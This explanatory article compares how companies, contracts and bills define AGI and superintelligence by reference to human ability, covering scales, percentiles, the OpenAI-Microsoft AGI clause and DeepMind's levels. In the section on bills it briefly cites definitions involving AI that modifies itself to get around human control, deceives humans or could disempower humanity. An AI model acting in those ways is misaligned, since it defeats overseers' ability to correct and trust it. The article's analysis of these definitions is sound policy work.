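# How intelligent AGI is meant to be: target levels relative to humans

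## What a target level of intelligence specifies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though sources differ on which humans and which tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Neither term has a unit of measurement, so companies trying to build such systems describe how capable those systems should be by comparing them with people, such as a typical adult, a top expert, a Nobel laureate, or all humans together. A capability described this way is a target level. Commentators also use target levels to decide whether a system already counts as AGI or superintelligence.

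Those decisions currently differ widely. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

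### The four parts

A target level of intelligence specifies a reference group, a set of tasks, a scale and a margin. The reference group is the people the AI is compared with, such as typical adults, skilled professionals or the best living experts. The tasks are the activities on which they are compared. The scale makes performance on those tasks comparable, for example as a test score, a rank or the hours a job takes. The margin is how far above the reference group the AI should be, and it may be zero, as when someone speaks of "human-level" AI. Other comparisons of performance have the same parts. If a coach claims that one runner covers 100 metres at least half a second faster than anyone else in the club, the reference group is the other members, the task is running 100 metres, the scale is seconds and the margin is half a second.

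Few people who state a target level spell out all four parts. A listener fills in the rest, often without noticing, and another listener fills it in otherwise. The phrase "smarter than the best human at most work" sounds fairly exact, yet two readers could take it to describe either of these machines:

| Part | The office generalist | The champion of every trade |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | The one living person with the best average over all the tasks | For each task, the living person who does it best |
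| Tasks | Just over half of the tasks that people do at a computer | Nine-tenths of all paid work, manual work included |
| Scale | Which of two finished pieces of work a judge prefers | Time needed to reach the same quality |
| Margin | Any lead, however small | One-tenth of the time |

The office generalist could be a fairly modest machine. Even the most gifted person has trained for only a few occupations, and would be worse than an ordinary professional at drafting a Portuguese lease or reconciling a company's accounts. A machine with an ordinary professional's skill at a little over half of desk work would therefore probably qualify as an office generalist, although a specialist would outperform it in every field. The champion of every trade has to outperform all of those specialists tenfold, and it also needs a body for physical work such as wiring a house.

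A target level of intelligence depends largely on which humans the AGI is compared with. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay on AI policy, defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It notes that no single human can do this, and that only a large group of top experts could if their abilities were combined. "The best human" may therefore mean one person or many experts together. The chapter also defines more limited grades for AI that works at the average human level and for AI that does most tasks at expert level.

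The choice between such readings matters because AI could satisfy one long before another. AI capabilities are jagged, meaning far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Helen Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that it once seemed possible that AI might improve evenly enough to meet different definitions at about the same time, but that it no longer does.

### Where the terms come from

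Target levels are older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reference group is the cleverest person, the tasks are all intellectual activities, and the margin is "far". Good gives no scale for measuring that margin, but his best-known argument does not need one. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This step requires only that the machine design machines better than people do, by any margin.

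The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. The word "rival" sets the minimum at human level. Complexity and speed are odd measures for this purpose, because they describe the machinery rather than the work it produces. Gubrud noted that electronic components already passed signals a million times faster than neurons, but that figure doesn't show how well a computer would plan a battle. He thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not tire and its owners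 could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities. Goertzel thought the provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for alternatives, and Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to 2002 or so in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, has a copyright date of 2007.

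In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel describe AGI as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself autonomously. This definition is almost entirely about tasks and gives no reference group or margin. They also list abilities a system should have to roughly emulate human general intelligence, including learning from teachers and improving at novel problems with experience, but they concede that the list may be "a little too anthropomorphic".

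Goertzel has kept to this position, with some looseness. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. In an account of another interview, Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, reports that Goertzel prefers not to compare machines with humans at all, while granting that the human level is an important yardstick for economists and sociologists. His reason is mathematical. One can treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve arbitrary computable goals in arbitrary computable environments, and on that definition humans have not come very far. Goertzel's own example, in Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, is that he cannot run a maze in 750 dimensions. In the same interview, however, he said that AGI informally means the ability to generalize "roughly as well as people can", and his survey of the field, *Artificial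 General Intelligence* (2014), gives its goal as general intelligence comparable to that of human beings and perhaps ultimately greater. People are a landmark in his usage, then, and the formal theory does without them. (Others go further and object that the human level is an unprincipled standard, which depends on whether anyone can rank intelligence on a single scale.)

### Generality and level

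A system's generality is how many kinds of task it can do, and its level is how well it does each one. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, as Musser puts it, but general, in that they would attempt almost anything a user typed. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives three more examples: a chess program that plays badly is narrow and weak; IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, was narrow and strong; and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was perhaps general and weak.

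Some disagreements over whether AGI exists arise because people use the term for different properties, either generality or a high level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses it for generality. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already argued that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. He complains that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI. Anyone who thinks of AGI as a high level of performance will find his claim absurd, even if they agree with him about what the 2023 models could and could not do.

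Goertzel recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggesting that a system able to do 95% of human jobs might deserve the name AGI. In the Digital Disruption interview, Goertzel said such a system could be extremely useful, but if it had trained for every one of those jobs, it would differ from a system that can make big leaps beyond its training. Counting the tasks each system can do would not distinguish them, so both would have to be tested on work that is new to them.

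Generality also comes in degrees. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical measure of it, but practical schemes mostly don't specify how to measure it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", with separate entries for narrow and general systems. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), they did not specify which tasks to use, or how many tasks distinguish a general system from a narrow one. Todd accepts that any such line is arbitrary, but considers the human level a natural place to draw it.

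### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A level of intelligence has to be placed on a scale, and the conclusions we can draw from it depend on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order. For example, the places in a race don't show how far apart the runners finished. The winner may have finished a hundredth of a second ahead of the runner-up, who may have finished a minute ahead of the third runner.

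On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36 instead of 2.

A ratio scale has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity. Mass is measured on a ratio scale. A 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram sack, and the ratio is the same in pounds or ounces.

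Changing units on a ratio scale multiplies every reading by a constant *k*, so the ratio of two readings *a* and *b* stays the same, since *ka*/*kb* = *a*/*b*. Changing from one interval scale to another can also add a constant *c* to every reading. The ratio then becomes (*ka* + *c*)/(*kb* + *c*), which changes with *c* unless the two readings are equal. "Twice as much" is therefore a fact about the thing measured only if *c* has to be zero.

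Intelligence tests have no such zero. The average IQ is 100 because the makers of the tests chose that number. If they had chosen 1,000 and kept the spacing, people who now score 140 and 70 would score 1,040 and 970. A score of 140 therefore doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70.

The same difficulty affects a thought experiment in Pennachin and Goertzel. They imagine an IQ test for computers and compare a program that scores 500 running on 5,000 machines with one that scores 100 on a single machine. They write that the 500-point program has more intelligence but less "efficient intelligence", meaning intelligence achieved with severely limited resources. The first claim requires only that a higher score means more intelligence. The second relies on dividing scores by machines, which gives 0.1 points per machine against 100, and this presupposes that a score of zero means no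 intelligence. If a program with no intelligence would score 100, the 500-point program would be the more efficient one.

Some quantities related to intelligence, such as the time a task takes, do have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful. Goertzel estimates in the Digital Disruption interview that AI tools have made his prototyping of research ideas 20 to 50 times faster. That ratio compares speeds, and it would also compare intelligence only if intelligence consisted of speed. Goertzel seems not to hold that view, since he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra does nothing he could not do on his own and simply does it faster.

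### Percentiles

Many target levels use percentiles, which are defined relative to a reference group. A result's percentile is the percentage of the group that scores below it, so a system that outscores 90 out of 100 people on a test is at the 90th percentile of those people. The 50th percentile is the median, or middle, of the group.

Burnell and colleagues propose to rate AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms on the same tasks under the same conditions. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most target levels are less specific about the comparison group, but a percentile means little without one. For example, a chess player who beats 95% of all adults may beat only half the members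 of a chess club.

Percentiles only rank people, so equal steps in percentile can correspond to very unequal steps in performance. For example, test makers fit IQ scores to a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. Moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile takes about 0.4 of an IQ point, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes about 4 points because far fewer people score in that region.

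Percentiles are even less informative at the top of the scale. Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities. A sample of 1,000 adults has about ten people above its 99th percentile, and the world's best mathematician is unlikely to be one of them. A system that narrowly beats the best person in the sample also gets the same percentile as one that wins by an enormous margin.

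## Targets stated by companies, contracts and lawmakers

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording has not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Other developers compare AI with different people on different tasks, and several have raised their target from matching people to surpassing them.

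### OpenAI's charter and its five levels

The charter is clearer about which tasks an AGI must do than about how well it must do them. The "humans" it must outperform could be the typical worker in each job or the best one, and any lead over them is enough. The tasks are also ambiguous, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs or the work that earns most of the money. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn $30,000 a year in shops, kitchens and care homes and 40 earn $120,000 a year at desks. An AI that outperforms every desk worker and nobody else covers 40% of the jobs but about 73% of the pay, so it is AGI if measured by pay but not if measured by number of jobs. An AI's share of valuable work could also shrink as people adopt it, because a task tends to earn less once a machine does it cheaply.

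The charter makes no exception for manual work, although later definitions usually do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI also defines AGI more loosely in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't mention work or anything else that could be counted.

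In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale of progress with five levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described them for Fortune:

1. Chatbots that hold a conversation
2. Problem solving at a human level
3. Agents, meaning systems that can take actions
4. AI that can aid in invention
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organization

Executives reportedly told employees that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, which they defined as doing basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools.

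Only Levels 2 and 5 compare AI with people, and the comparison jumps from one person with a doctorate to a whole organization. Levels 3 and 4 name a kind of activity without saying how well the AI must do it, so an agent that books the wrong flights could still count as Level 3. Systems also may not reach the levels in order, since one might help inventors (Level 4) before anyone could trust it to act alone (Level 3). Goldman points out that the list doesn't mention AGI. A very good Level 3 system could already meet the charter's definition of AGI if its actions included most paid work, but someone else could reasonably require Level 5.

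Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become less interested in setting a threshold for AGI. He said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", and that he and his interviewer would probably disagree even about the year. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term, and was beginning to aim beyond it at superintelligence. In *Our principles* (April 2026), he uses the terms "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" without defining either. The abbreviation AGI appears a dozen times in OpenAI's charter and twice in the new principles, although the mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The German news site heise online summed up the change in the headline of *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) as less AGI and more about power.

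### Google DeepMind: typical people and Einstein

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post on Google DeepMind's blog, defines AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Google (2025) repeated the definition on its own blog a day later. Equalling humans is enough to meet this definition, and the word "cognitive" excludes manual work. Cognitive tasks have no prices and no agreed list, so there is no obvious way to count "most" of them, whereas OpenAI's "most" could be counted in two ways.

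Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and one of the post's four authors, has a more specific threshold that he calls "Minimal AGI". According to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of an episode of the company's podcast, he requires at minimum that the system can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". The reference group is therefore ordinary people. Legg mentions non-technical people who ask him whether AI doesn't already have human intelligence, given that it speaks more languages than they do and is better than they are at mathematics and physics. Under his definition, those abilities don't make up for failing at something an ordinary adult finds easy.

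Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, sets the level much higher. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the AI would start with some of the main ideas. It would still have to find the mathematics and the final equations, which took Einstein about four more years.

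Almost everyone who has ever lived, including nearly all physicists, would fail this test. It measures the top of human ability in one field but little of the breadth of human abilities, because a system built for theoretical physics might pass it without being able to plan a dinner. Hassabis's definition also requires breadth, so an AI could meet Legg's definition of Minimal AGI years before it met Hassabis's definition. AI News reports that the company's 2025 paper on AGI safety is about a third level, "Exceptional AGI", at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

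### Anthropic: Nobel laureates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and tied to science fiction. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It would work through a computer, as a remote employee does, and take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks without constant supervision.

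A Nobel laureate is an awkward standard because laureates usually win for work in one field, and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering. Amodei's examples suggest that the AI is meant to outdo someone of laureate standing in each field separately. That is harder than beating one laureate at everything, because a laureate in chemistry may be a mediocre programmer and an amateur in most other fields.

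He also gives two quantities that have a true zero, the number of copies and their speed. The computers used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, and each copy could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", so he compares the individual system with a Nobel laureate and the whole datacenter with a population of laureates. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic used almost the same description but set a lower threshold: intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.

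### Developers that aim at superintelligence

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group and a major shareholder in OpenAI, states a target above human level on its corporate website. In *Message from Chairman & CEO*, Masayoshi Son says the company aims to become the No. 1 "platform provider" for artificial superintelligence (ASI), and that AI will "far surpass human intelligence" in the ASI era. He includes robots that work in factories, on farms and in deep water, so the target covers physical as well as cognitive tasks. He also wants ASI to be guided by wisdom and to operate in harmony with human morality, a condition on its behavior that greater ability alone would not satisfy.

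Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but did not say how far above humans that would be. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised superintelligence to everyone and described what people might do with it, such as create things and become better friends, but he did not compare it with any human either. A few months earlier, before he joined Meta, its AI chief Alexandr Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Zuckerberg's letter does not adopt that definition as Meta's target.

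Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for something less general. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced in November 2025 that his team would work towards "humanist superintelligence", which he described as problem-oriented and tending towards the domain specific. One of his examples was expert-level performance across the full range of medical diagnosis. A system that reached that level but had no ability in fields such as law or plumbing would be too narrow to count as superintelligence in the usual sense, even if it diagnosed patients better than any doctor.

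Elon Musk's company xAI set out in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, a goal that doesn't specify a level of intelligence. In an April 2024 interview, Musk predicted that AGI would arrive within two years if it was defined as smarter than the smartest human, which he offered as one possible definition.

Two Chinese developers also state different targets. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI, but gave no test for reaching it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was ASI, which would improve itself and surpass humans. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then assists them, and finally surpasses them.

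The following table sorts these targets by their parts. "Not stated" means that the quoted statement leaves the part open.

| Developer and target | Reference group | Tasks | Scale | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AGI (2018) | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Economic value, with no method of counting | Any lead |
| Google DeepMind, AGI (2025) | "Humans" | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated | Zero |
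| Legg, Minimal AGI | Typical people | Cognitive things people can typically do | Not stated | Zero |
| Hassabis, AGI | Humans at their best, such as Einstein | The full range of cognitive abilities | Not stated, though one test is pass or fail | Zero |
| Anthropic, powerful AI (2024) | Nobel laureates | Most relevant fields | Speed, for one part of the claim | Smarter than a laureate, and 10 to 100 times as fast as a human |
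| SoftBank, ASI | "Human intelligence" | Mental and physical work | Not stated | "Far" |
| Microsoft, humanist superintelligence (2025) | Experts, in the medical example | Particular domains | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, Musk's AGI (2024) | The smartest human | Not stated | Not stated | Any lead |
| Alibaba, ASI (2025) | Humans | Not stated | Not stated | Above humans |
| Meta and Safe Superintelligence, superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
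| DeepSeek, AGI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The scale column has the fewest entries. When developers imply a unit, it is money or speed, neither of which measures intelligence. Without a scale, nobody can disprove a company's claim that it has passed its target.

### When the targets moved above human level

Most of the shifts from AGI to superintelligence as the stated goal came in 2024 and 2025. Son spoke mainly of AGI in October 2023 and of ASI by June 2024. Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, and by mid-2025 he had moved its AI work into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI wrote about how governments should handle superintelligence in May 2023, but Altman announced the change of aim in January 2025. At Alibaba, Wu called AGI the company's foremost goal in February 2025 and a starting point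 seven months later.

Microsoft's case is partly contractual. Microsoft (2025) announced on October 28 that a new agreement with OpenAI allowed it to "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". Nine days later, Suleyman announced the goal of humanist superintelligence.

However, a new word doesn't always mean a higher level. In 2023, Son described AGI as far more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which most people would call superintelligence. He now says that the "brain computer" in SoftBank's 2010 plan for the next thirty years was "precisely what is now called ASI". SoftBank's target was therefore superhuman under all three names. Suleyman's superintelligence would need less breadth than DeepMind's AGI. There is no way to tell how much Meta's target rose, because Zuckerberg's letter doesn't specify a level.

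Hassabis and Legg still use the term AGI. DeepMind can keep the older name and have an ambitious target because Hassabis's version of AGI already includes the best that humans have done.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A vague target matters more when somebody's rights depend on it than when it appears in a speech. OpenAI attached a promise to its definition of AGI from the start. In its charter, it promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether the promise applies depends on what counts as success, since a rival near Legg's threshold might still be far from Hassabis's.

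When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise capital. OpenAI's published rules later gave its board the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and excluded such a system from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Under this arrangement, which commentators call the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain from a low threshold for AGI, because Microsoft's rights to new systems would end sooner, while Microsoft stood to gain from a high one.

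The charter's definition was a weak basis for such a decision, and in 2023 the companies privately agreed on a different one. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes the main passage.

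Profit is measured on a ratio scale, and an accountant can check it. But the $100 billion profit threshold specifies no human reference group or list of tasks, and it could misclassify systems in both directions. A narrow system that designed one very successful drug might earn that much without being able to write a letter. A system that outperformed every human at everything might earn very little if five competitors sold equally good ones at cost. The figure came from the cap on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. In effect it protected the investors, because their rights could not lapse until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay them all they were owed.

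Applying the profit figure still required judgment, because the reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, and a company can argue about what its systems could earn long before they earn it.

In the October 2025 agreement the companies changed who decides. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. By then less depended on the answer. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models made after AGI. Three other terms still turned on AGI:

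- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would have exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to outside programmers until AGI.

Microsoft did not say who would sit on the panel or publish the definition of AGI it would apply. A panel can weigh evidence that a profit figure leaves out, but experts who disagree about what AGI is would also disagree about whether a system qualified. The agreement did contain one measurable limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, it had to keep to thresholds on computing power, which the companies set well above the amount used to train the leading models of the time.

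On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Neither announcement explicitly says that the AGI clause has ended. Willison concludes that it has, as do the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026), who read the words about technology progress as removing the condition. This is the natural reading, since fixed dates now set the limits that AGI used to set. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats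 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president said in September that a new model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which would no longer affect the payments.

### Definitions in public statements and bills

Lawmakers cannot renegotiate a definition of AGI every few months, as two companies can. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it would be "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Recent proposals mostly avoid the term and try to define superintelligence instead.

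The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organized the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. This public appeal calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets a lower bar of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks".

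Both versions compare AI with all humans, the strictest possible reference group, since an AI fails the test on a task if even one living person is better at it. But the release omits "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". An AI that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would therefore be superintelligent under the release's definition but not under the Statement's. People who signed the Statement and read the release might think both described the same ban.

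In the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a federal testing program for advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and could potentially modify itself to get around human control. A human-level AI could therefore qualify if it met the other conditions. The program would assess superintelligence, but the bill does not ban it outright. The bill's text on Congress.wiki sets fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

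The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

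The sponsors changed their definition within those three weeks. The first summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to have them. This definition of superintelligence would have banned AGI too, because it includes AGI as DeepMind defines it, which is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI.

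By September 23 the sponsors were describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This wording appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* and in the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The AI now has to exceed humans, not just equal them, and a "broad range" has become "most". The sponsors still don't specify which humans. If the reference group is typical adults, a prosecutor could argue that some existing model already exceeds them across most domains. If it is the best expert in each domain, the same model might fall well short. The choice of reference group matters because a defendant could face 20 years in prison.

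Both versions also count an AI as superintelligence if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, regardless of how its intelligence compares with that of humans. The later version adds destroying humanity. A narrow system could meet this condition, for instance one exceptionally good at designing pathogens and poor at everything else.

President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" another meaning in the same week. He told the United Nations that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and Common Dreams reports that he has directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. In documents that follow the order, the term could refer to any AI system, including a spam filter.

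The bill's list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, may be its most far-reaching part. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six. Roll Call mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. None of these traits requires an AI to be better than any particular person.

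Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the list already covers existing systems. The magazine, which is critical of the bill, cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill's sponsors say in their press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the ban would apply to existing models, whichever humans the definition of superintelligence uses for comparison.

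## Placing AI within the range of human ability

The bills and most company targets compare AI with humans without giving a procedure for making the comparison. Several groups of researchers have proposed giving an AI system and a group of people the same tasks, then seeing where the system's results fall within the range of the people's results.

An AI's percentile rank depends heavily on which people it is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score around the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* treats such figures as a bit misleading, partly because GPT-4's training data may have included some exam questions. In 2024, Eric Martínez re-examined the result and found that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, when many candidates are retaking it after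 failing. He estimated that the same score fell at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of candidates who passed.

### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems on both performance and generality. It rates narrow systems, which do one clearly defined set of tasks, separately from general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new ones.

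| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
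| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

These ratings date from September 2023. A revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but did not rate newer systems, so "None" in the last column is not evidence about 2026 models.

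The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd defends this choice by pointing out that employers fill most jobs with people who specialize in the work, rather than with randomly selected people.

Comparing a system only with adults who have a skill sets a much higher target when the skill is rare. Suppose 2% of adults can draft a contract. A system that equals the median of those adults beats half of them and all of the 98% who can't draft one, which puts it at the 99th percentile of all adults. In general, if a fraction *s* of adults has the skill and the system beats a fraction *p* of them, it beats 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults. Here that is 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. For a skill that nearly everyone has, such as holding a conversation, the system's percentile among skilled adults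 is almost the same as its percentile among all adults.

"Competent" is thus a more demanding level than it sounds. A Competent AGI would match the typical accountant at accounting, the typical translator at translation, and so on across most cognitive work, which no living person can do.

Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own comparison group. An Expert system has to outperform 90% of people skilled at a task, but they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, and most people are not skilled at drawing. They also suggest that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because few users could write instructions that got the best out of it. They base their levels on what a system can do in a demonstration, since legal or social obstacles might keep even a very capable system out of use.

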